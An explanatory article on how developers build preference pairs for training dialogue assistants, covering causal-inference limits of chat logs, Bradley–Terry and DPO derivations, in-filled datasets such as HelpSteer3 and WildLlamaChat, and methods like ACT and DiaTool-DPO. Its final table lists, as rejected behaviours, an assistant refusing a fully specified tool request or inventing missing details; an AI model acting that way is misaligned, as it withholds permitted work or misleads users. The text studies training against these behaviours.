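# How preference data for AI dialogue is built when real conversations cannot supply it

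## Why real conversations never contain the comparison

Developers train the language models behind chat assistants in stages. A model first learns to predict text, then to imitate example conversations. Developers later adjust it with preference data, which records that a person or another model marked one reply as better than another. Preference data is appealing partly because, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) observe in *Direct Preference Optimization*, people's relative judgements of quality are often easier to collect than expert demonstrations of a good reply.

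In dialogue, whether a reply is good depends on what came before it. The *conversation state* is everything said up to and including the user's latest message. A *follow-up response* is the assistant's next message in that state. A *preference pair* consists of two follow-up responses to the same state, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. An ordinary conversation contains only one response to each state, so the other response in the pair has to come from somewhere else.

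Suppose a user writes, "How long does a football game last?" The assistant could answer "ninety minutes", which is correct for association football, or it could ask whether the user means association football or American football, where regulation play lasts sixty minutes. A user who meant association football gets what they wanted from the direct answer and would lose a little time to the question, but a user who meant American football gets a wrong number from the direct answer, perhaps without noticing. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) gives an example in which GPT-4 and Gemini each assumed one meaning of "football" and answered.

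### One reaction out of two

In the state *s*, the assistant can send the direct answer *a* or the clarifying question *b*. *Y(a)* and *Y(b)* are how the user would react to each. *Y* can be anything measurable afterwards, such as a satisfaction rating or whether the user left with the right number. Statisticians call *Y(a)* and *Y(b)* potential outcomes because each describes what would happen under one choice, whether or not the assistant makes it. For this user at this moment, the effect of asking rather than answering is *Y(b) − Y(a)*.

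Nobody can observe that difference, because the assistant sends only one message and the user reacts only to that one. The statistician Paul Holland named this the fundamental problem of causal inference. In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), he gives the example of a fourth grader who spends a year on either a new arithmetic programme or the standard one. A test at the end of the year shows the result of only the programme the child took. Holland also stresses that an effect is always relative to some alternative, so "the effect of the clarifying question" has meaning only if one adds "compared with answering directly".

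Even very large chat logs have the same gap. *Offline Regularised Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models Alignment* (Richemond, Tang and colleagues, 2024) argues that preference datasets "do not occur naturally in the wild", because most data from user logs consists of a prompt, a single response and perhaps a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. The logged responses are also not a random sample, because they come from whichever model the company was running at the time. *Causal Methods for LLM Development and Evaluation* (Frauen, Brockschmidt and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about logged data throughout the development of language models.

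### Why near substitutes fail

Comparing two users who asked the same thing but received different responses assumes that both would react identically to the same response. Holland calls this assumption unit homogeneity. Laboratory scientists make it plausible by preparing their samples carefully, but no one does this for users. Two people can type the football question word for word when one is settling a bet about the Super Bowl and the other is planning an afternoon around a cup final.

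After the opening message, even the words differ between conversations. In *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, Fresh and Shin (2026) imagine an experiment in which a chatbot sends the same uncivil opening to a therapist and an internet troll. The therapist calms the exchange down and the troll escalates it, so within a few messages they are in different conversations, and the difference comes from traits that also affect how they will answer the final survey. The same divergence is a problem in reinforcement learning, which trains agents by rewarding good results. *RTPO* (2026), which proposes a training method for agents that act over many turns, points out that several attempts at one query can reach quite different states by a given turn. The difference between two attempts' results then reflects both the quality of the latest message and how favourable its starting state was.

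The other remedy is to show the same user the second response after the first. This kind of repeated trial works for Holland's example of a light switch, which can be flicked off and then on to compare the results. It requires that the result does not change with time and that the first trial does not affect the second. The second condition fails when the user remembers the first response. A user who has read "ninety minutes" and then receives the clarifying question knows what the assistant assumed, and may have realised only then that their original question was ambiguous, so the reaction to *b* after *a* is a different quantity from *Y(b)*.

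A more serious workaround is to compare averages across many users. If an experimenter assigns responses at random, the average reaction in each group estimates the average of *Y(a)* or *Y(b)*, although no individual contributes both. *Is That Clear?* (2026) used this design with participants who consulted an assistant on three everyday decisions. The assistant asked some participants clarifying questions before responding and responded to the others directly. This kind of experiment can show whether asking helps on average, but not which participants it helped.

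That limitation matters less for training than it seems. The assistant's only input is *s*, which doesn't reveal which sport the user has in mind, so training requires the average reaction to *a* and to *b* among all the people who might be in that state. A company could estimate this for a very common opening question by randomly choosing which response each user receives. A few messages later, there are too few people to compare because, as Fresh and Shin put it, each realised history is effectively unique. They suggest two alternatives. An experimenter can randomise the next message at selected turns, but this identifies the effect only for the kinds of history where the randomising took place. Or the experimenter can group histories by a summary such as topic or tone, but this changes the question to how a message performs in broadly similar conversations.

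Some products do produce two responses to one state. Side-by-side displays show a user two replies and ask for a choice, and regenerate buttons let a user request a second reply after seeing the first. Both interrupt the conversation. In the football example, a user who sees the two responses together learns from the clarifying question that "ninety minutes" rests on a guess, and judges that answer accordingly. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2025) treats the whole display as the treatment and writes the resulting label as *L(s; a, b)*, the preference a person would state if shown *a* and *b* in state *s*. That label is useful and observable, but it is a reaction to the display. It does not include *Y(a)* or *Y(b)*, the reactions to receiving one message in the normal course of a chat.

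### The missing parts

What a conversation leaves out comes apart into pieces, and the methods for building preference data differ mainly in which pieces they supply.

| Missing part | In the football example | Methods that supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The alternative response | The clarifying question that the assistant did not send | Sampling more responses from models; asking people to write or edit them |
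| The judgement | Whether asking was better than answering | Human annotators; a model as judge; inference from users' reactions in logs |
| The later course of the conversation | What the user would have replied to the question, and whether the final answer suited them | Continuing each branch with a user simulator, a model that writes the user's messages |
| The state itself | The football question, if no recorded user has asked it | Writing or simulating conversations |

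The last row applies to situations that are rare or private, or in which the assistant has not yet been deployed. A developer preparing an assistant for people in a medical emergency may have no transcripts, or none it is allowed to use.

An annotator who compares *a* with *b* can judge between them but doesn't see how the conversation would have continued. This puts the clarifying question at a disadvantage, because its value lies entirely in the next exchange. Zhang and colleagues suspect that this is one reason assistants so rarely ask, because annotators who see only the conversation so far may prefer a complete answer that guesses what the user meant to a question that leaves the request unanswered for now. They therefore simulate the user's reply, let the model answer again, and judge the original response by the answer it led to.

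Another approach is to estimate from logs. Propensity weighting, for instance, weights recorded responses according to how likely the logging policy, the model that produced them, was to send them. This requires no new responses, but it estimates the average result of a different way of responding rather than which of two particular responses is better.

Most of these methods replace the user's reaction with a judgement. The label records what an annotator or a model thinks of *a* and *b*, but the aim was to learn what each would have done for the person asking. The two can agree closely, and their agreement should be measured for each method.

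### Why training needs two responses to the same state

The requirement that both responses answer the same state follows from the mathematics of the training methods. The usual starting point is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians devised in 1952 for paired comparisons and which Frauen and colleagues still describe in 2026 as the dominant approach to preference learning. In its original form, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets out, each item has a positive strength *p*, and a judge prefers item *i* to item *j* with probability *pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ)*. Writing each strength as the exponential of a score *r* turns this into a function of the difference between scores:

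$$P(b \succ a \mid s) = \frac{e^{r(s,b)}}{e^{r(s,a)} + e^{r(s,b)}} = \sigma\big(r(s,b) - r(s,a)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If the two scores are equal, the judge picks either response half the time. A lead of one point gives *b* a 73% chance of winning, and a lead of two points gives it 88%. A reward model is a network that learns the scores. Developers train it on preference pairs so that it assigns high probability to the choices the judges made, by minimising

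$$\mathcal{L}_{R} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(r(s, y_{w}) - r(s, y_{l})\big)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen response and $y_l$ the rejected one.

If we add to every score an amount *c(s)* that depends only on the state, the difference becomes *r(s,b) + c(s) − r(s,a) − c(s)*, and *c(s)* cancels. Such an amount could arise because a patient user, for example, might be happier with any reply than an angry user would be. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states as a formal proposition that shifts that depend only on the prompt leave all the preference probabilities unchanged. We therefore cannot learn from the data how good a state is overall, and training does not require that information.

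Comparing responses from different states can reverse the preference, as an example with invented numbers shows. With a patient user, a direct answer scores 3 and a clarifying question scores 4. With a user who is angry after two wrong answers, they score −2 and −1. Asking is better by one point in both states. But if the log contains a direct answer to the patient user and a clarifying question to the angry one, pairing these two records compares 3 with −1, and the formula gives a 98% probability that the direct answer is preferred. A model trained on this pair learns that answering is much better, although it was worse in both states.

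Only what the state adds equally to every response cancels. A state can also change which response is better, and that effect rightly remains in the difference. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar give the example that an ideal summary is more concise than an ideal piece of creative writing, so whether a short reply ranks above a long one depends on the kind of task.

Direct preference optimization, or DPO, depends on the same cancellation even more heavily. It dispenses with the separate reward model and trains the policy itself, a policy being a model seen as a rule that gives each possible response a probability in each state. Rafailov and colleagues begin with the standard aim of earning high reward without drifting far from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, usually the model as it stood before this stage. The number β sets how strongly training penalises the drift. The best policy for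 that aim has a known form:

$$\pi(y \mid s) = \frac{1}{Z(s)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)\, e^{\,r(s,y)/\beta}$$

The term *Z(s)* makes the probabilities add up to one. It is a sum over every response the model could possibly give, which makes it very expensive to estimate. Solving the equation for the reward gives

$$r(s,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid s)} + \beta \log Z(s)$$

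The troublesome term depends on *s* alone. Put this expression into the Bradley–Terry formula for two responses to one state, and β log *Z(s)* appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. What remains is the DPO loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_w \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid s)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi(y_l \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid s)}\right)\right]$$

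Minimising the loss raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, and adjusts the policy most on pairs that it currently ranks wrongly. If the two responses had come from different states *s* and *t*, the formula would still contain the difference between log *Z(s)* and log *Z(t)*, which is hard to compute.

Methods that train without pairs of responses are left with a term that a pair would cancel. Richemond and colleagues train on single rated responses and have to fit a second function, *V(s)*, to estimate this term. They show that leaving it out biases the training, and that errors in *V* can carry over into the policy. A related problem arises when comparing whole conversations. *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents* (2024) finds that the normalising terms do not cancel directly when the winning and losing sequences differ in length,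 and has to rework the comparison so that they do.

For reward models, the rule is less strict than common practice suggests. In *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, Sun, Shen and Ton (2024) find no inherent advantage in comparing only responses to the same prompt. They argue, with experiments on six base models and two datasets, that comparisons across prompts can produce better reward models. But their analysis assumes that all responses to all prompts have values on a single scale, and that a judge has compared the two items on that scale. The reward model must then also learn how the state contributes to a response's value. No judge has compared two unrelated records in a chat log, and standard DPO cannot use comparisons across states at all.

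As Sun and colleagues interpret it, Bradley–Terry also assumes that each response has a fixed value, that each annotator adds a personal bias, and that the differences between biases follow a logistic distribution, which is a bell-shaped curve. No set of scores can fit circular preferences, such as *a* over *b*, *b* over *c* and *c* over *a*. The data are also sparse. In Chatbot Arena, a public contest between models, more than 1.7 million comparisons covered 130 models, whereas a typical response in a preference dataset appears in only one comparison. A reward model therefore has to generalise from the text of other responses.

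### When recorded reactions can stand in for missing ones

Since half of the potential outcomes are always missing, any use of recorded reactions to fill them in rests on assumptions. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar and Fresh and Shin adapt the same three from the general theory of causal inference: consistency, no confounding and overlap. If *A* is the response that the assistant actually sent, they allow the step

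$$\mathbb{E}[\,Y(a) \mid s\,] = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid s, A = a\,]$$

The left side is the average reaction that users in state *s* would have if all of them received *a*. The right side is the average reaction among those who did receive it, which can be calculated from a log.

**Consistency** means that the recorded reaction to *a* is the reaction *Y(a)*, and that *a* is one definite thing. It fails if some users saw the clarifying question as plain text and others saw it with two buttons, but the log records both as the same message. It can also fail because of context. In an example from Fresh and Shin, an assistant tells two people that it understands their concern about democratic institutions. The sentence reads as sincere after a respectful exchange but as sarcasm after a string of dismissive replies, so an analyst who labels both "expresses understanding" merges two treatments.

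**No confounding** means that, among users in the same state, nothing hidden affects both which response they receive and how they react. Clarifying questions can easily violate this condition. In *PersonaCUABench* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer for varied simulated users, agents asked clarifying questions more often on tasks where the original request also failed (7.5% against 2.9% on tasks about finding information). A naive comparison would therefore make the questions look responsible for failures that came from harder tasks. Differences between users also cause confounding. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe medical experts who ask about niche topics, receive replies full of jargon and like them. A reward model trained on their choices may learn to predict that people in general like jargon.

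An AI assistant that picks its reply using only the transcript and random sampling cannot respond to anything about the user that the transcript lacks, so an analyst with the full transcript has a record of every common cause of the reply and the outcome. This is no longer true if the model also drew on a memory of earlier chats, hidden instructions or a routing rule that the log omits. In practice, it also stops being true when the analyst replaces unique transcripts with summaries. Looking only at the start of conversations, before users and assistants have had time to shape each other's behaviour, reduces the bias but does not remove it, according to *Quantifying the Causal Effects of Conversational Tendencies* (2020). Randomly assigning the response deals with the problem directly.

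**Overlap** means that every response of interest had some chance of being sent in the state in question. If the assistant never asks about football, we can't learn from its logs how users react when it does. Requiring overlap for exact wording is impractical, since almost any particular sentence has a negligible chance of appearing. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar relax the condition to cover features of responses, such as truthfulness or length, but these features still have to vary separately. They trained reward models on data in which truthfulness and instruction-following were correlated to different degrees, then tested them on examples where the two diverged. Accuracy was 64.5% when the training data had no correlation between the features and 57.8% when the correlation was 0.9. On test data resembling the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%, so an ordinary held-out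 test would have missed most of the drop.

The overlap between answering and asking in a log depends heavily on which model produced it. *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (2025) examined real interaction logs and found people three times as likely as language models to clarify. Newer models differ widely. On the multi-turn tasks of *MultiVerse* (2026), a benchmark for agents that use software tools, Gemini 3.5 Flash consulted the user in 47.7% of cases, the lowest share, and GPT-6 Astra in 96.2%, the highest. Yet on the information tasks in *PersonaCUABench*, where users often left requirements unsaid, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a clarifying question in more than 5% of cases. The models asked 609 questions in total across that benchmark, of which 24% concerned something the user had left out and more than half concerned something the user had already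 said.

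## Where the conversation states come from

Every preference pair starts from a conversation that stops at a user's message. Developers get these conversation states in four main ways. They cut recorded conversations short, keep the user's half of a recorded conversation and have a model rewrite the assistant's half, build a conversation around a single prompt, or let two models talk to each other. Because the two sides of a conversation respond to each other, changing one side can leave the other replying to something that is no longer there.

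### Cutting recorded conversations

A recorded conversation with four user messages contains four states, one ending at each message. To use a state, the developer discards everything after it and collects new responses to its last message. The exchange up to that point is real, and the user's messages respond to the replies that come before them.

The largest public source is *WildChat* (Zhao, Ren and colleagues, 2024), which offered free access to chatbots running GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to anyone who agreed to have their transcripts published. Between April 2023 and May 2024 it collected just over a million conversations containing about 2.6 million user messages. Subtracting the opening messages leaves about 1.6 million follow-up states. Only 41% of the conversations have more than one exchange, and only 3.7% have more than ten. The older ShareGPT collection has about 94,000 conversations that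 ChatGPT users chose to share, averaging 3.5 exchanges each.

The users in these logs are not a representative sample of the public. WildChat ran on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, and links to it spread on Reddit, so Zhao and colleagues suspect that many users work in IT. Even so, in a sample of conversations, 61.9% of English opening messages asked for help with writing and 6.7% asked for code. English makes up 53% of WildChat and 92% of ShareGPT. WildChat also required no account, and *Trust No Bot* (2024) warns that WildChat's set-up may attract people with sensitive or disallowed tasks. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 6.05% of user messages in WildChat but only 0.16% in ShareGPT, whose users chose which conversations to share.

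Raw logs are also repetitive. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) describes cleaning a newer release, WildChat-4.8M. Removing duplicates and non-English conversations left about 1.02 million conversations, and a filter for repeated seven-word sequences then removed three quarters of those. A developer who samples states at random from such a log will mostly get variations on a few popular prompts.

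### Rewriting the assistant's half

Some developers can't use the recorded replies, because many model providers forbid using their models' output to build competing models. For *HelpSteer3-Preference*, Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wanted a dataset of human preferences that companies could use freely, so they took the users' messages from WildChat and ShareGPT and deleted ChatGPT's replies. Models with permissive licences wrote new replies to every user message except the last. Two different models then each answered the last message. Annotators saw the conversation with its new replies and compared only the two final responses.

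This step, called in-filling, can make the conversation incoherent. Suppose ChatGPT originally answered the football question from the previous section with "ninety minutes", and the user wrote back, "No, I meant the American kind." A different model then fills in the first reply and says that an American football game has sixty minutes of regulation play. The user's second message stays the same, so the user now appears to reject a correct answer.

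One candidate response apologises for the mix-up and says sixty minutes, while another explains that the sixty minutes already given is the American figure. The apology was right in the original conversation, but nobody made a mistake in the rebuilt one, so a careful annotator will probably choose the explanation. The pair is formally valid because both candidates answer the same state, but it trains the model to handle a confused user when the real user was not confused. The annotation guidelines allow for such cases by asking annotators to judge how well a response handles a "nonsensical" beginning to a conversation.

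How often this happens depends on how often users refer back to earlier replies. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had GPT-5 classify the later user messages in 350 conversations from WildChat and ShareLM, another collection of real chats. It classified 36.4% as new requests that made sense alone, 30.5% as concrete feedback on an earlier reply, and 33.1% as referring back without giving concrete feedback. In-filling does not harm the first group. At most, the other two groups are at risk, about 64% of the messages, and the true figure is lower because some refer only to the user's own earlier messages. The conversations all had five to ten exchanges, so the shares may differ in shorter ones.

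An earlier dataset in the same series took more trouble over coherence. For HelpSteer2, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *HelpSteer2*, trained a model specifically to fill in missing replies and showed it all the user's messages in advance, including the later ones. If *s* is the conversation so far, *a* the missing reply and *u* the user's next recorded message, a good replacement is a likely draw from

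$$p(a \mid s, u) \;\propto\; p(a \mid s)\; p(u \mid s, a)$$

The first factor measures how plausible *a* is as an assistant's reply at that point, and the second measures how plausible *u* is as a message from a user who has just read *a*. The procedure approximates this by sampling 16 candidate replies for each gap and ranking them in three ways. One reward model scores how well a reply fits the rest of the conversation. A second model, trained on users' messages, scores how likely the next user message is given the reply. A third model, also a reward model, scores general helpfulness and safety. The reply with the best average rank goes into the conversation.

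In one of the paper's examples, a user wants to calm a friend who is about to resign, and the next recorded message asks for a joke about people resigning. The chosen reply suggests trying humour, so the request for a joke follows naturally. The researchers inspected several conversations by hand and found most coherent, although some contradictions and unhelpful replies remained. They argue that this matters little because annotators can still evaluate the last response in context. Annotators can do so, but as the football example shows, they may then be judging a response to a situation the user was never in.

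Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, made a similar reconstruction, WildLlamaChat. They were training a Llama model and did not want it to learn from GPT's output, so they kept only the user messages from WildChat and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write the assistant's replies from the surrounding context. Before that, they removed non-English prompts, a common template for generating image prompts, and conversations of more than ten turns. They kept users with three to a hundred conversations who had given meaningful feedback.

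Mismatched replies are a bigger problem here than in HelpSteer3-Preference, because the study treats each user message as evidence about the reply before it. In one WildChat conversation, a user who had requested a 2,000-word essay complained, "i said 2000 + word". The user was complaining about ChatGPT's essay, but in the reconstructed conversation the complaint follows Llama's, which may be a different length. If Llama's essay was long enough, a rewrite that responds to the complaint corrects a fault the essay didn't have. Jin and colleagues discard rewrites that a reward model scores below the reply they replace, which should catch some of these cases, but they report no check on whether the user's messages still fit the conversation.

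### Building a conversation around one prompt

The mismatch disappears if no user message depends on an earlier reply. *TURNWISE* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) builds conversations this way. It starts from a single prompt, most often the kind of data that developers already have. GPT-4.1 then writes more user messages, generating each one independently from that prompt. Some are paraphrases, which imitate a user who was unhappy with an answer and tries again. Others are related questions, which imitate someone exploring a topic. These messages go before the original prompt, and a model writes the replies in between. The finished conversation has two to eight user messages, the last of which is the original prompt.

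Because the original prompt comes last, any preference pair already attached to it can be reused. For example, a pair about how to store basil can follow a conversation on growing herbs. But whoever labelled the pair had not seen that conversation. If an earlier reply has already explained how to store basil, a response that repeats the explanation may no longer be the better one. This problem is especially likely in the paraphrased conversations, where the user has already asked for the same thing several times. The paper's experiments do not test reused labels. They use new pairs, with the chosen response from a strong model such as GPT-4.1 and the rejected one from a weak model such as GPT-3.5 Turbo.

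The baseline is self-talk, in which a language model also plays the user and writes each message after reading the conversation so far. Graf and colleagues had the simulated user amend earlier instructions, ask for clarification or build on something the assistant had said. Self-talk therefore produces real follow-ups, which stacking cannot, but it costs more to run and the conversation can drift. A later section discusses whether a model writes the way people do.

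To measure the effect of each kind of data, the researchers added it to the training of Olmo 3 7B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI. They used GPT-4.1 to choose the better of two responses from the same model, one given at the end of a conversation and the other given to the final request alone. A win rate of 50% would mean that the conversation did no harm.

| Data added to training | Win rate after supervised fine-tuning | Win rate after DPO |
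|---|---|---|
| None | 30.1% | 35.0% |
| 10,000 stacked conversations | 42.9% | 41.2% |
| 10,000 conversations, stacked and self-talk mixed | 41.9% | 40.9% |
| 20,000 conversations, stacked and self-talk mixed | 42.7% | 44.2% |
| The 10,000 mixed conversations, cut to one user message each | 40.2% | 38.9% |

At equal size, stacking alone beats the mixture by 1.0 point after supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate example replies, and by 0.3 points after DPO. Each result comes from a single run, so the 0.3-point difference could easily be noise. On a second test, which compares the model with fixed GPT-4 responses, stacking has a clearer lead after fine-tuning (24.1% against 20.7%) and again almost none after DPO. Graf and colleagues never trained on self-talk alone, so its separate effect is unknown. Fine-tuning on stacked conversations also lowered the score on a test of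 following instructions from 81.3 to 76.7, a drop that DPO largely avoided.

In the last row of the table, conversations cut down to a single user message still produced 10.1 of the 11.8 points gained in fine-tuning and 3.9 of the 5.9 gained in DPO. Much of the improvement therefore came from extra chat data of any kind. On the second test, the full conversations scored higher after fine-tuning (20.7% against 16.9%), but the two versions were level after DPO. The test conversations also resemble the stacked training data, since each of their user messages is a related but self-contained request. A better score on them is therefore little evidence of how a model handles messages that depend on earlier turns, such as "No, I meant the American kind."

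### Whether the model would reach these states

A conversation state can be coherent and still be useless for the model in training. If a new model always asks which sport the user means by "football", nobody will have to correct it about American football, so a preference pair built on that correction trains it for a situation it won't encounter. States from the original WildChat follow replies by GPT-3.5 and early GPT-4, so they reflect those models' habits and mistakes.

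*Regressing the Relative Future* (2024) identifies *covariate shift*, a mismatch between the situations in training and those in use, as a weakness of training on conversation histories that an earlier version of the model wrote. To address this, it generates new conversations with the current model after each round of training. The idea goes back to DAgger, a 2011 method for training an agent on the situations that its own behaviour leads to. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) instead collects conversations from the deployed model between updates and scores new candidate responses at points within them. These conversations contain both real users' messages and the current model's replies, but only a developer with a deployed product can collect them.

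How much the mismatch matters depends on what the user asks next. When Graf and colleagues rebuilt their test with earlier replies from the much weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo, the win rates of their trained models changed by at most two points, but the requests in that test were self-contained. In the real conversations that Huang and colleagues examined, models often carried over errors from earlier replies. In one case, a user asked for code that plotted data one way and later asked for a different method, and the model copied a setting from the old code that caused a bug in the new code. In-filling with a weak model can put such errors in the state, where they may affect both responses in the pair.

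States that suit the model may also be hard to judge. *Multi-Turn On-Policy Distillation with Prefix Replay* (2026) describes this tension in distillation, where a student model learns from a stronger teacher. The student needs to train on conversations like those it produces, but the teacher's guidance becomes less reliable as those conversations differ more from what the teacher would have written.

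### Situations missing from the logs

Some situations hardly appear in the logs. OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 0.05% of WildChat's turns for self-harm, and the rate in ShareGPT rounds to zero. The tool looks for explicit content, so it may miss people in distress who write indirectly. Dataset builders then remove much of what remains. The guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference tell annotators to skip requests for medical, legal or financial advice, such as "What should I do if I'm feeling depressed or suicidal?", and to skip a request for a fictional dialogue between a psychologist and a patient with self-harm tendencies. There are good reasons to spare annotators this material, but the resulting data has no comparisons for some of the conversations in which a poor response could do the most harm.

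A developer who needs such states has to write them. Jin and colleagues did this to fill a less sensitive gap, because they knew of no open dataset of real users working through complex reasoning problems with an assistant. They took 10,000 incorrect solutions from PRM800K, a collection of maths solutions in which people marked each step as right or wrong. Each conversation opens with the problem and the assistant's faulty solution. A simulated user then points to the first wrong step with a comment such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error", without correcting it. The researchers describe this as realistic user behaviour, but they report no comparison with messages from real people. Real users may miss the first wrong step or object to a correct one.

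Graf and colleagues checked the conversations in their test more thoroughly. They first read more than 200 real conversations to see how people continue a chat, and based the paraphrases and related questions on what they found. GPT-4.1 then flagged 64 doubtful turns in the generated conversations. The researchers inspected each one, rewrote 22 and deleted 39, then read a random 100 conversations to confirm that they were coherent and on topic. The same procedure could catch a crisis conversation that contradicts itself, but checking whether its messages resemble what people in a crisis write would require real examples or reviewers who have worked with such people.

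## Writing the alternative responses

Developers need two responses to the same point in a conversation, and a log contains at most one. They can produce others by sampling one model several times, sampling several models, instructing a model to respond in a particular way, or revising an existing response. The choice of method matters because the trained model learns whatever distinguishes chosen responses from rejected ones, including differences nobody intended.

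### Sampling, instructing and revising

Language models choose their words partly at random, so one model can give several different responses to the same state. These responses share a vocabulary and a style, which keeps accidental differences between them small. But a small set of samples will often miss behaviors that are rare for the model. If it asks a clarifying question 5% of the time, four samples will include a question in only about 19% of states. In the other states, every pair consists of two direct answers.

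Sampling from several models makes the responses more varied. UltraFeedback, a widely used preference dataset, takes four responses to each prompt from a pool of 17 models. Some developers then skip the judging and assume that the stronger model wrote the better response. *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an Intel dataset in which GPT-4 wrote every chosen response and a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model wrote every rejected one. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (Geng, Ivison and colleagues, 2025) tested this shortcut on two small models from the same family, and GPT-4o, acting as judge, chose the larger model's response in 80.5% of pairs.

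A developer can use instructions to get behaviour that sampling alone rarely produces. In the football example, the developer can tell a model to ask which sport the user means, then tell it to answer without asking.

Revision changes only part of an existing response. *LLM-Driven Preference Data Synthesis for Proactive Prediction of the Next User Utterance* (Wang, Ning and colleagues, 2026) describes SPaR, a method that refines pairs until the two responses differ mainly in how well they follow the instruction. The paper's own method, ProUtt, uses revision to train a model that predicts the user's next message. A language model first reasons about what the user wants next. If its prediction matches the real message, ProUtt spoils the reasoning with intentions from later in the conversation, and the spoiled version becomes the rejected one. If the prediction is wrong, ProUtt repairs the reasoning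 with the user's actual next intention, and the repaired version becomes the chosen one. User complaints can also guide revisions, as a later section explains.

### ACT: performing the opposite action

Action-Based Contrastive Self-Training, or ACT, trains a model to recognise when it should ask a clarifying question. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Learning to Clarify*. It needs conversations in which each assistant turn has a label, either "clarify" or "answer". The first phase builds one preference pair from each turn:

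1. Take the recorded response as the winner and note its action.
2. Select the opposite action.
3. Prompt a capable model (Gemini Ultra 1.0 in the experiments) to write a response that performs the opposite action. This response is the loser.

If the recorded assistant asked which kind of football the user meant, Gemini writes a direct answer. The second phase updates each pair with an attempt by the model in training:

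1. The model samples its own response to the state.
2. A classifier identifies the action. If it is the wrong one, the sampled response replaces Gemini's as the loser.
3. If the model correctly asked a question, a user simulator replies, and the two continue until the model gives an answer.
4. ACT compares the final answer with the recorded one. If they are close enough, the whole simulated exchange becomes the winner. Otherwise it becomes the loser.
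5. DPO updates the model on the revised pair.

A model gets no credit for asking a good question if it ignores the reply. For example, a user might ask how long a football game lasts. If the model asks which kind of football, learns that the user means American football and still answers "ninety minutes", the exchange is labeled as the rejected one.

Chen and colleagues trained Zephyr, a seven-billion-parameter model, on 50, 100 or 250 conversations. They compared ACT with supervised fine-tuning and with a "naive" form of DPO that always prefers Gemini Ultra's response to one from the smaller Gemini Pro, whatever action each performs. The table gives results on PACIFIC, a set of questions about financial tables and text. "Timing" measures how well the model chooses between asking and answering, with equal weight for each action. "Answers" measures the quality of the final answers in conversations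 where the model had asked a question. Both are F1 scores out of 100.

| Training method | Timing: 50 | Timing: 100 | Timing: 250 | Answers: 50 | Answers: 100 | Answers: 250 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.0 | 82.3 | 86.9 | 43.5 | 49.9 | 56.7 |
| Naive DPO | 59.4 | 61.3 | 87.7 | 35.6 | 39.7 | 57.4 |
| ACT | 82.2 | 86.0 | 89.6 | 57.2 | 57.4 | 62.0 |

ACT is most useful when conversations are scarce. Its lead over fine-tuning in timing shrinks from 13.2 points with 50 conversations to 2.7 with 250. When the score covers every question, including those the model answered immediately, ACT leads by only 61.9 to 61.3 with 50 conversations. When writing database queries, ACT trained on 250 conversations was correct 52.3% of the time, while ordinary fine-tuning on all 14,000 was correct 63.1% of the time.

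The researchers also tested the method with parts removed, using 50 PACIFIC conversations. When they picked the winning and losing actions at random, the timing score fell to 63.2, below fine-tuning. With the first-phase pairs alone, timing reached 74.8, but answers after a question scored only 40.5, again below fine-tuning. Adding the model's own samples raised the two scores to 81.4 and 50.1, and simulating the rest of the conversation raised them to 82.2 and 57.2. The samples improved timing more than the simulation did, while the simulation mainly improved how the model used the user's reply. *Learning to clarify* (Chen and Sun, 2025), a later summary for Google Research, reports that ACT also outperformed a fine-tuned Gemini Pro on final answers, by 61.9 to 45.6.

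The tests simulated users the same way as the training, so ACT was scored on a kind of exchange it had been trained on. The method also assumes that the recorded action was right, which Chen and colleagues name among its biggest limitations. Ordinary chat logs would therefore be a poor source, because assistants in them seldom ask questions and the first phase would make clarifying questions the rejected response in nearly every pair.

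### DiaTool-DPO: pairs from types of request

ACT takes the right action from a recording, whereas *DiaTool-DPO* (Jung, Lee and colleagues, 2025) derives it from the task. Its assistant calls software tools, each of which needs certain details. A restaurant-booking tool, for example, might need a date, a time and a number of guests. The assistant should ask a question only when the request leaves out a detail the tool needs.

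The method divides a conversation into five stages: the start, a tool selected with details missing, a tool selected with all details known, waiting for the tool, and completion. Each type of request has one correct path through these stages, and conversations that follow a wrong path are used as the rejected ones.

| Request | Chosen conversation | Rejected conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Contains every detail | Calls the tool at once | Asks for details it already has; refuses |
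| Lacks some details | Asks for them, then calls the tool | Invents some or all of them; refuses |
| Needs a tool the assistant lacks | Refuses | Calls the missing tool anyway |

Jung and colleagues started with an existing set of tool-use conversations. GPT-4 Turbo removed details from complete requests and wrote the questions and replies that would recover them. Deleting a tool from the assistant's list created requests that it should refuse. This produced 16,794 pairs of whole conversations. The two conversations in a pair share only the opening request and the list of tools, because a user who receives a question has to reply to it. This makes the comparison looser than one between two responses at the same point in a conversation.

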